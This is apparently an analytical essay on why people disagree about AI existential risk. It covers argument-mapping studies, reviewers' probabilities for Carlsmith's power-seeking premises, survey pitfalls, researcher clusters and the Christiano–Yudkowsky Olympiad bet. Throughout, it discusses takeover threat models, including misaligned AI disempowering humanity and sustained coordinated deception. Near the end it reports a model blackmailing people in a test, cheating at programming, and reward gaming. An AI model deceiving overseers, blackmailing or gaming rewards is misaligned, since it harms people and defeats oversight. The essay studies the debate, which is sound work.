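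On average, 40.1 percent of the root disagreements in a pair were about causal claims and 25.7 percent were about forecasts. Forecasts made up only 10.7 percent of the premises in those arguments, so their share of the roots was more than twice their share of the premises. Current facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the roots. Value judgments accounted for 11.1 percent of the roots. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which concerned and sceptical forecasters argued for months, likewise found little sign of a moral conflict.

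The 25.7 percent covers all claims about what will happen, including how capable AI will become and who will build it, so it isn't a share for takeoff speed alone. Some causal claims also concern speed. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. The argument that technology is outpacing human oversight, which is plainly partly about speed, came up almost as often.

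Separating root divergences from the rest can matter a lot when judging the role of speed, as the pairing of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy shows. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent. The models found seven divergences between the two, of which three were roots. The first was whether AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and the third was whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following each new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

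The other four divergences all derived from the question about gradual arrival. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether adding guardrails step by step can make AI safe, whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will obey, whether better AI is easier to control, and whether AI is more like a turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades, or a perpetual motion machine. Speed's share of the disagreement is a third if we count only the root divergences, because gradual arrival is one of three, but about 70 percent if we count them all, because gradual arrival and its derivatives make up five of the seven.

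Even the lower figure may be too high. The models contrasted LeCun's premise that AI will arrive gradually with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malevolent people. Yampolskiy's premise doesn't mention speed, and someone could accept both. He concludes that nobody can guarantee *permanent* safety, partly because checking a program mathematically never gives complete certainty. That would still be true if AI took thirty years to pass human level. If Yampolskiy came to agree with LeCun about gradual arrival, he would presumably still make this objection, so by the study's own test it shouldn't count as derivative.

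The predictions about which disagreements would disappear if the two men settled the others come from language model simulations, and neither man was asked. Two doctoral students checked an earlier stage of the work and accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models can summarize an argument but little evidence that they can predict which part of it the speaker would give up first.

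Another problem with using stated arguments to explain beliefs, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, is that what people express may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. A podcast guest is explaining a view to strangers, often years after forming it, and will naturally choose reasons that are easy to follow. It is easy to say "It will happen gradually", but a feeling for how neural networks generalize may take a career to acquire and be nearly impossible to put into words. Guests will also talk about takeoff if the host asks about it. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in by assuming the speaker was coherent. Filling in premises makes the arguments tidier and probably makes the beliefs look more dependent on one another than they are.

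### Carlsmith's reviewers

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that broke the risk into six premises and gave a probability for each. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Their estimates are now mostly of historical interest, but they are useful here because many people with very different views answered the same questions.

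The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation. The next is that there will be strong incentives to build it. The third is that it will be much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power than to build a dangerous version that people still want to deploy. After that come serious failures, with AIs seeking power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage, then the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and lastly the judgment that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. All figures are percentages:

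| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | Serious failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
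| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The top two rows look like a worldview cluster, because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high estimates nearly everywhere. But sorting people by their overall estimates would also group Wallace with the anonymous engineer, who both put the risk at 2 percent for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted both that the technology would arrive by 2070 and that alignment would be hard, but thought serious failures almost certain if the first three premises all held. The engineer expected both, but thought serious failures unlikely even then.

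If pessimism were a single attitude, reviewers with a high estimate for one premise would tend to have high estimates for the rest. Across the ten reviewers other than Carlsmith, the ten pairwise correlations among the first five premises average about 0.27. The highest, 0.81, is between the premise that alignment is hard and the premise that failures would lead to disempowerment. However, these figures depend heavily on Thorstad, who put both of those premises below 1 percent. Without Thorstad, the average falls to 0.17 and half the correlations are negative, while the correlation between the first premise and the difficulty of alignment rises from 0.52 to 0.89. Because removing one reviewer changes the results this much, they aren't good evidence for or against clusters.

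The table omits two reviewers whose answers don't fit its columns. Nate Soares combined several premises, with every component at 85 percent or above, and arrived at a risk of at least 77 percent, which fits the idea of a general pessimism. An anonymous computer scientist doesn't fit that idea, because this reviewer was almost certain that the technology would arrive but put the chance of disempowerment far below 1 percent.

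A larger group gives clearer evidence against a single underlying attitude. In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected estimates from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, who worked alone at first. Among the 20 who gave estimates for all of the first five premises, the same ten correlations range from about −0.36 to 0.28 and average almost exactly zero. By May 2023, after discussion and with some new members, the group expected dangerous AI to be easier to build than safe AI, but also expected people to stop it. Its typical estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three, including 5 percent for disempowerment against Carlsmith's 40.

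This test would miss some clusters, because people estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Suppose an optimist thinks alignment will probably be easy. If asked to assume that it turned out to be hard, the optimist has to imagine a world where their judgment was wrong, and may then expect other things to go wrong there too. Their later estimates would be higher than their general outlook suggests, which would hide part of the correlation.

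Some people also give an overall estimate well above the product of their estimates for each premise. Kokotajlo's six estimates multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent, and he worried that splitting an argument into stages makes the outcome look too unlikely. One superforecaster's estimates multiply to 0.4 percent, but the same person put the overall risk at 15 percent. Their overall estimates are evidently based on more than the listed premises.

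Takeoff speed isn't one of the six premises, but it came up in the reviewers' comments. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned AI fairly easily unless there was a FOOM or the AIs kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Carlsmith listed the plausibility of a sudden takeoff among possible background disagreements with Soares. If speed affected the reviewers' numbers, it probably had the most effect on the disempowerment premise, to which Aschenbrenner gave 20 percent and Kokotajlo 95. But that premise also depends on institutions, computer security and whether AIs would cooperate with one another, and each reviewer gave a single number for all of it.

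### How a survey can credit the wrong belief

A survey that did ask about takeoff speed would still have to separate it from the beliefs that go with it. The usual tool is regression, which measures how strongly each belief predicts a person's risk estimate when the other beliefs are held fixed. This requires people who differ on one belief and agree on the other. If views on speed and generalization have a correlation of 0.9, there are few such people. The standard errors, which measure how much the results would vary between samples, are then about 2.3 times as large (1/√(1 − 0.9²)) as if the beliefs were uncorrelated.

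To make up for this, researchers would need about 5.3 times as many respondents. A survey of 111 people would be as informative about each belief's effect as a survey of 21 people whose two beliefs were unrelated. The estimated effect of speed could easily be indistinguishable from zero even if speed mattered a lot, and a careless reader would conclude that speed doesn't matter. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors grow by only 15 percent.

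A larger sample solves that problem, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by measurement error. Take the earlier example, in which people's risk estimates depend entirely on their views about generalization, which have a correlation of 0.8 with their views on speed. Suppose researchers measure speed perfectly, by asking for a number of years, but measure generalization with a vague statement and a five-point scale, so that half the variation in the answers is noise. On a scale where 1 would mean that a belief fully determines the risk estimate, the regression gives speed a weight of 0.59 and generalization 0.37. Speed gets the larger weight even though it has no effect on the risk estimates, because people's answers about speed track their views on generalization more closely than their answers about generalization do.

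A survey can also understate how much takeoff speed explains if it measures beliefs about speed less accurately than the other belief. "Takeoff" means hours to one respondent and an economic doubling time to another, so a careless question about speed could produce noisier answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by defining the terms and asking several questions about each belief.

Noise also makes beliefs look less connected than they are. If half the variation in the answers to each of two questions is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will show up as 0.4. The weak correlations in Field's survey, which measured most beliefs with one statement each, could therefore come from beliefs that are quite closely connected.

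The choice of respondents can create a cluster. Field's survey included the statements that people can always turn AIs off and that the risks are overstated. Even if answers to the two were unrelated within each profession, differences between the average answers of safety researchers, academics and industry professionals would produce a correlation of about 0.16. Nearly all of it would come from the handful of safety researchers, who rejected both statements. If Field had recruited fifty safety researchers, the two viewpoints would have looked far more distinct, even with everyone's beliefs unchanged.

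Estimates of AI risk vary widely between samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment was about 50 percent before the event. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The audience had chosen to come, the organizers had slightly changed the question, and AI had advanced in the meantime. In a pooled sample, any trait or belief more common among people who attend such events would appear to be linked to high estimates, even if it had no influence on them.

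The wording of the statements also affects how they cluster. All three statements in Field's "tool" cluster express a relaxed view of AI, and both statements in the "agent" cluster express a worried one. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which is enough to make statements that lean the same way correlate. Two of the five statements are also close to opinions about the risk itself. Unsurprisingly, people who think others overstate catastrophic risks are less inclined to say researchers should be concerned about them.

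### Groups drawn by hand

People who know the field often group their colleagues from experience, without statistics. A well-known example is *Five clusters of alignment researchers*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The MIRI cluster, centred on Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks doom is very likely because it expects AIs to seek power and deceive people. The structural risk cluster also thinks doom is more likely than not, but worries more about competition and interactions among many AIs. The Constellation cluster, named after a shared office, includes Christiano and Shlegeris and is more optimistic than either. The prosaic cluster prefers experiments to theory and expects powerful AI soon. The mainstream cluster is closest to ordinary machine learning and typically worries more about misuse.

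Everyone on this list works on alignment, so Field's nine statements would probably put most of them at the same end of the scale. Ngo's grouping is therefore closer to the dispute between pessimists and moderates. It also reflects people's reasons, which a survey of risk estimates would miss. Such a survey would combine the MIRI and structural risk clusters because people in both expect doom, though the two groups would probably disagree about what a slower takeoff would change.

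But we can't use these groups to test whether beliefs cluster, because Ngo used the beliefs to form the groups. The groups also mix beliefs with styles of work, and takeoff speed isn't among the features listed. Ngo warned that any such division is "very lossy" and asked readers not to exaggerate the differences. *aog's shortform* divides people differently, describing two especially influential groups, one that wants to pause or stop AI development and another that works with the companies on technical safety. It puts Anthropic in the second group with Constellation and Redwood, whereas Ngo puts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a different cluster from Christiano and Shlegeris.

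A grouping of views on AI can include takeoff speed and still show little about its influence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes three typical positions on the future of AI. Some people expect larger versions of today's systems to reach AGI soon, others think AGI needs new ideas, and others doubt that AGI will transform the economy quickly even when it arrives. Each position is supposed to combine views on whether current methods suffice, how fast the economy will adopt AI, and how takeoff will go. The report describes two main answers to the first question, two to the second and three to the third, so there are twelve possible combinations. The three positions are useful for planning, but nobody has counted how many people hold each combination, and Sarma and colleagues say that individual experts often hold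 hybrid views.

### Asking about takeoff and risk together

Newer research has begun to ask the same people about both subjects. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what that would lead to, and how dangerous it would be. They also discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion, so the interviews come closer to takeoff speed than any of the older data.

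Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, such as a shortage of computing power, so at least 11 did both. They may have thought an explosion unlikely but disastrous, or that automated research would be dangerous even at a slower pace. Either way, many who doubt explosive growth are still seriously worried, which would be uncommon if worry depended mainly on expecting an explosion.

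Seventeen interviewees feared that AI would develop too fast for regulators, institutions or human understanding to keep up. Eighteen thought automated research would make the other risks from AI worse. Most therefore accepted a link between pace and danger, though they disagreed about how fast AI would develop.

Views also varied by employer. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Several interviewees offered explanations. Company researchers have watched progress from the inside and talk about these scenarios at work, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics said that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could make them look like cranks. Companies also have an incentive to impress investors.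 Any of these factors could influence someone's views on both takeoff and risk.

The evidence has limits. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, one researcher developed the coding categories alone, and a language model sorted people's positions on several questions. Field and colleagues also recorded whether people considered the risk severe, which doesn't distinguish pessimists from moderates.

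The Forecasting Research Institute has a better chance of connecting the two subjects, because it repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round in which panellists predicted when AGI and a scenario of "rapid AI progress" would arrive. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers another round, in which they estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. For many questions in that round, they gave separate answers for different scenarios of AI progress. Matching each panellist's answers across rounds would show whether the people who expect rapid progress soonest also expect the most danger. But the date when rapid progress arrives concerns timelines, which can vary independently of takeoff speed.

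## Testing worldviews against separable premises

A survey can show that people who expect a fast takeoff also tend to expect AI to resist control and governments to fail, but it can't show what happens to a person's other beliefs when they abandon one. If the beliefs are separable premises, the others should stay as they were. If they form a worldview, the person will either replace the lost belief with another or lose several at once. To tell which, we have to follow individuals over time. A few people in this debate have made that easier by stating their probabilities, and in one case making a bet, before the events they were predicting.

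### What the two accounts predict

The strongest evidence that the premises are separable comes from how people answer hypothetical questions. When Shlegeris supposed that the world gets three years with human-level AI and kept his other views fixed, he judged takeover a third as likely. Christiano expects a slower takeoff but has a low opinion of institutions. People who were simply loyal to a side would find either hard to do.

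The case for worldviews begins with the two sides often thinking in different terms, rather than giving different probabilities to the same claim. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists takeoff speed among several widely used concepts that Larsen considers bad, and suggests that people in AI safety should argue more openly about how they frame the situation. In the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano's side drew on research into how often past technologies, such as ships and bridges, had improved in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky said that bridge lengths were irrelevant and that AGI just arrives one day, like the Wright brothers' first flight, rather than offering a different estimate of how often such jumps happen. Someone who switched from one position to the other would change both what they count as evidence and what they conclude from it.

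The two accounts lead us to expect different things:

| | If premises are separable | If worldviews do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed positions | Common and stable | Rare, or held briefly on the way to one side |
| A change of mind about speed | The risk estimate moves and little else does | Other beliefs adjust to protect the risk estimate, or everything moves together |
| A surprising event | Both sides adjust in the same direction | Each side takes it as support |

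The worldview account is harder to refute because it allows two opposite results in the middle row. It also leaves room to redescribe a good deal after the fact. Collier conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares don't need an intelligence explosion, but replaced it with a "radical discontinuity" and kept the same verdict on their book. Collier may have changed the premise to preserve a worldview, or may simply have found better words for the premise that mattered all along, and nothing in the exchange can settle which.

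### Duhem, Quine and the blame for a failed prediction

Philosophers of science have known for over a century that people can keep a belief after its predictions fail. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction from it takes other assumptions too. His example was the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem pointed out that this result showed that at least one of the theory's assumptions was false, but not which one. A determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed the account of how water acts on them. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all of our beliefs, arguing that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough of the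 others.

Neither of them thought this was always a mistake. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein later replaced. The astronomers couldn't have told the two cases apart by logic alone, and Duhem thought scientists had to rely on good sense.

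In an invented example, a pessimist is 90 percent sure that today's alignment methods would fail on superintelligence, and 60 percent sure that problems of this kind show up early, in weaker models. If both beliefs are true, the models have only a 5 percent chance of behaving well for a year. Otherwise, the chance is 50 percent. If the models do behave well for a year, the rules of probability imply that the pessimist's confidence that the methods would fail should drop only to 81 percent, while confidence in early signs should fall to 22 percent. A moderate who began at 30 percent on failure and 60 percent on early signs should end at 16 and 52 percent.

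Both people followed the same rule, even though the pessimist seems to be dodging the evidence by giving up a minor belief to save the important one. Both also became less worried, and each one's odds that the methods will fail fell by the same proportion, just over half. So we can't infer much about whether somebody is dogmatic just because they absorbed a surprise by adjusting other beliefs. It would be more telling if the two had moved in opposite directions. That can happen only if they disagree about what the evidence would look like if the methods were going to fail, and more evidence won't resolve that disagreement.

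### People with mixed positions

Moderates who expect a fast takeoff aren't hard to find. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, has studied AI forecasts for years. In an October 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, she argued that an intelligence explosion may be approaching, but that society could prepare for it with early warning systems, rules on openness and a plan to use AI labour on the problems that AI creates. Byrnes expects an even faster takeoff but is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Field and colleagues also interviewed people who doubted that growth would be explosive but were seriously worried.

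The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is a useful case because he gives a separate probability for each of his premises. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Harms replied at length. He gives a 90 percent chance that people eventually build AI capable of seizing power. He then gives a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 30 percent that better methods also fail, 40 percent that nobody catches the AI misbehaving and shuts it down in time, and 80 percent that it can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 percent. He calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, and says that even this figure is insanely high.

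None of his five steps mentions takeoff speed. The fourth depends on it most obviously, because an AI that becomes unbeatable in a week may never have a visible near miss. If a fast takeoff ruled out near misses, the 40 percent would become 100 percent and his estimate would rise to 6.5 percent. He would still be a moderate, because most of his optimism comes from thinking alignment will probably work. Harms, who disagrees with nearly everything else in the review, praises him for seeing that the book's argument doesn't depend on speed either.

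It is harder to find a pessimist who expects a gradual takeoff. MIRI's researchers say that doom would be likely even in a gradual takeoff, but most of them don't predict one. Harms refers readers who want a less Yudkowskian route to disaster to Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, in which people gradually lose their influence to AI systems, but Christiano is a moderate. Carl Shulman comes closer. In the 2021 debate he sided with Christiano in doubting that AGI would arrive through one huge algorithmic leap, though he expected progress to accelerate wildly as AI improved its own hardware and software. Cotra mentioned that Shulman's estimate of the chance of doom was higher than Christiano's, but didn't say by how much. Other such pessimists may belong to Ngo's structural risk cluster, whose account of doom doesn't require a sudden jump.

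Mixed positions are common among people with mid-range estimates of the probability of doom, and some people have held them for years. They are rare among people who are nearly certain of doom. The worldview account predicts this, but basic probability also explains it. To put the probability of doom at 95 percent, a person has to reject nearly every way things could go well, and a slow takeoff makes several of those ways more plausible.

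### Looking for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 debate trying to find something to bet on. Two people who disagree deeply about how technology develops ought to disagree about something in the next few years that they can bet on.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet because each thought his view followed from the way the world already looked. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky expected that whenever he pointed to a trend, Christiano would say he predicted the same trend. Cotra suggested betting on whether results on a set of AI ability tests would depart from their past trends. Yudkowsky liked this in principle, but he thought anything with a benchmark would probably stay on trend for a while, partly because developers aim at benchmarks. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that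 progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to graph, even if it doesn't look gradual as it happens.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about events that had already happened. In November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience. He wrote that, if the reports were right, it flatly contradicted Christiano's view of present-day AI. One estimate put the improvement over earlier programs at about fourfold. Christiano wasn't impressed. He guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, that few people had been working on the problem, and that nobody would make money from it. He was claiming only that crowded and valuable fields advance steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the research that leads to AGI might also be in an area few people had worked on.

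This looks like the pattern in the bottom row of the table, with each man fitting the same event into what he already believed. However, Christiano also said he would be really surprised by a big commercial application that came from a clever idea in a neglected field, such as the Atari paper turning out to be a crucial ingredient for making robots work. A few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had opened a conversation with a link he described as an iota of evidence for Christiano's view over his own. People who are only defending a worldview don't usually do either.

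Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet mostly because their predictions diverge late. Yudkowsky listed events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he noted that it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win before the end of the world, so Yudkowsky would have little use for the money.

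### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where talented teenagers attempt six problems over two days. This was a well-known challenge in AI. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance of gold.

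Christiano also wrote that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 percent to about 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had thought the event twice as likely as Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome.

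For a gold medal to raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, Christiano must have thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming. If he gave a gold medal an 8 percent chance overall, he gave it about a 13 percent chance if a hard takeoff was coming and just under 6 percent otherwise. So a gold medal would have surprised him in either case, and it could change his view of takeoff only because it would have been somewhat less surprising if a hard takeoff was coming.

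Christiano also acknowledged that the bet tested little, because it depended mainly on his hunches about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, which was his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. A reader added that most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky on this question, and Christiano acknowledged that this made him uneasy. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion.

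In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a language model that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, and the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* paid out. He had explained in detail how he would judge the bet in a comment on that market, and had added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. But he had also given only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and no model solved it. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the outcome not very clear-cut for this reason.

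It is even less clear whether the medal supported Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. Christiano had planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff if an AI won gold early, because that would suggest that progress depends on who decides to put in the engineering effort, rather than on gradually building bigger models. OpenAI's researchers gave an account that fits both views. Someone who favored Yudkowsky's view could stress that a small team had pursued an idea few colleagues believed in, and that its success surprised many people at the company. But someone who favored Christiano's could cite the model itself, which was a general one hardly tailored to the contest and used more reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem, in the industry's most crowded area of research.

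### Reading the gold medal

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributed the result to bad luck in the choice of problems. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had ever solved, so the contest was unlikely to reveal a new ability. Mowshowitz, however, said that the more he thought about the details, the more freaked out he got.

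The comments on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) were just as divided. One reader, Cole Wyeth, said that the gold had obviously been coming and that nobody paying attention should change their mind. Another replied that the market had stood at about 40 percent just before the announcement, so plenty of attentive people had been unsure. A third thought the announcement was bad news for AI progress. That reader would have expected this performance simply from training bigger models harder, so if OpenAI had needed a breakthrough, the ordinary methods must be doing worse than they looked. A mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes thought the result was on schedule, because the length of tasks AI could do had been rising steadily.

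The worldview account predicts that the two sides will read an event like this differently. People did read it differently, but they didn't divide into those two sides. Mikhail Samin, who is more than 70 percent confident that AI will kill everyone, had also been more than 70 percent confident that it would win gold by 2027. Wyeth had expected the gold too, and had bet on it when the market was at around 20 percent, but he thought the problems needed only routine techniques and no new concepts. When asked whether he still believed that language models would stall on original work, he said he had changed his mind only slightly. How people read the medal depended more on what they thought of language models than on how likely they thought doom was. A few dozen comments on one website are a small sample, but they don't look like a disagreement between two opposed worldviews.

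The bet also shows that correlated beliefs can be held separately. In 2022 Christiano linked an early gold both to earlier AI and to a harder takeoff. In 2025 a reader recalled that people used to conflate late arrival with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. By then many people expected AI to arrive soon and improve smoothly. Mowshowitz observed that plenty of them now gave 40 percent to dates like 2029, whereas Christiano had given 40 percent to 2040. If early arrival and sudden takeoff had belonged to one indivisible worldview, these people should have come to expect a sudden takeoff as well.

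### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

AI improved quickly enough in 2025 and 2026 to change many forecasts, and the changes to the forecast in *AI 2027* have been recorded more carefully than most. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating the work of programmers in early 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, later expected this in late 2029. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which he founded, reported that he had moved the date earlier again, though not all the way back to early 2027.

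Kokotajlo's fear of a takeover doesn't seem to have eased as his timelines lengthened. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, recorded in September 2025, he said that AGI could arrive by 2029, that nobody knew how to specify its values, and that there might be only a few years left to find out. On the separable account too, his estimate of the risk should have stayed roughly the same, because someone who thinks AI will be dangerous whenever it comes has no reason to worry much less if it comes two years later. So a critic couldn't infer from this alone that he is keeping the conclusion to preserve his worldview.

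One of the changes illustrates Duhem's point. By early 2026 critics could compare the scenario's predictions with what had happened, and progress had fallen far short on one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting figure, the amount by which AI was already speeding up research in April 2025. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, so it is easy to blame for a failed prediction. The explanation may still be correct, and the author openly called the revision a relevant change of mind, even if it wasn't the kind the critics meant.

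Geoffrey Hinton's stated estimate hasn't changed either. He gave 10 to 20 percent in both December 2024 and August 2026, although AI had advanced a lot in between. His view could still have changed considerably within a range that wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both sides' risk estimates also barely changed after months of argument.

The most useful case would be a person who changed their mind about takeoff *speed* and estimated the risk both before and after, but none of these cases fits that description. Christiano came closest. He said in advance how much a gold medal would change his views on timelines and takeoff, but not how much it would change his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Without such a case, we can only work out what change would be reasonable. The invented moderate thought a fast takeoff would add 40 percentage points of risk,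 so raising the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent should add 8 points to their overall estimate. That increase would be easy to miss in the round numbers people give in interviews. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its timelines and takeoff forecasts every quarter. If its members also published their risk estimates each quarter, we could begin to test whether those estimates change with their views on takeoff speed.

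### The charge of unfalsifiability

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which accuses the pessimists of holding a theory that no evidence could disprove and compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They would lose their business if governments did what Yudkowsky wants. That commercial interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

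Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory predicts disaster from superintelligence but makes no definite predictions about the systems that come before it. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its developers never trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model repeatedly trained to say friendly things will say them whatever its real aims are. Barnett and colleagues reply that anybody's good behaviour could be explained away like this. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody trained the colleague to bring biscuits. Even so, if pessimists don't accept friendly behaviour as evidence of friendly aims, it is fair to ask what behaviour they would accept.

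The two sides read some of the same events in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list half a dozen episodes as evidence that AIs develop alien drives, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, one that cheated at programming, and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all thoroughly human. They conclude that the list supports a theory of human drives, and that an AI with roughly human morals should worry us no more than a very clever person would. One commenter replied that this would still be worrying, since a single person with overwhelming power and ordinary selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

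Harms and Bentham's Bulldog had a similar exchange. The blogger wrote that AI models to date are nice and friendly. Harms disagreed and named several that weren't. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that they look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. In conversation, the blogger conceded that the models had seemed nice mostly because they weren't agents. If so, we can't infer from their behavior whether future AIs, which will be agents, will be safe.

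Sometimes the two sides agree about how training works and disagree only about whether that is good. Barnett and colleagues say that you *do* get what you train for, just as someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. Harms makes the same observation about an AI trained on the approval of slaveholders, which would learn to defend slavery. Barnett and colleagues find this reassuring because it makes AI predictable, while Harms finds it alarming because the trainers' judgments may be bad. Since they already agree that training works, more experiments on that question would not bring them closer.

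When Barnett made this charge on an earlier occasion, one pessimist answered with an analogy to a fire. People who warn that a fire will kill the dog can test their predictions against those of people who expect the fire to go out, but not against those of people who agree that it will keep getting hotter and think the dog will somehow survive. Pessimists likewise predicted powerful, general AI agents when most people didn't, and they can't be blamed if the remaining optimists predict the same agents. On this view, two theories that agree about everything until the end are equally untestable against each other.

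That is right about pairs of theories, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Another participant pointed out that we can test a theory that says the sky is green, or one that says it isn't, but not one that allows either. Barnett objects that pessimism looks like the last of these, because it allows AIs to behave well or badly beforehand. Pessimists also can't take much credit for predicting that AIs would learn to game their tests. As a commenter on the essay noted, researchers were describing this by 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

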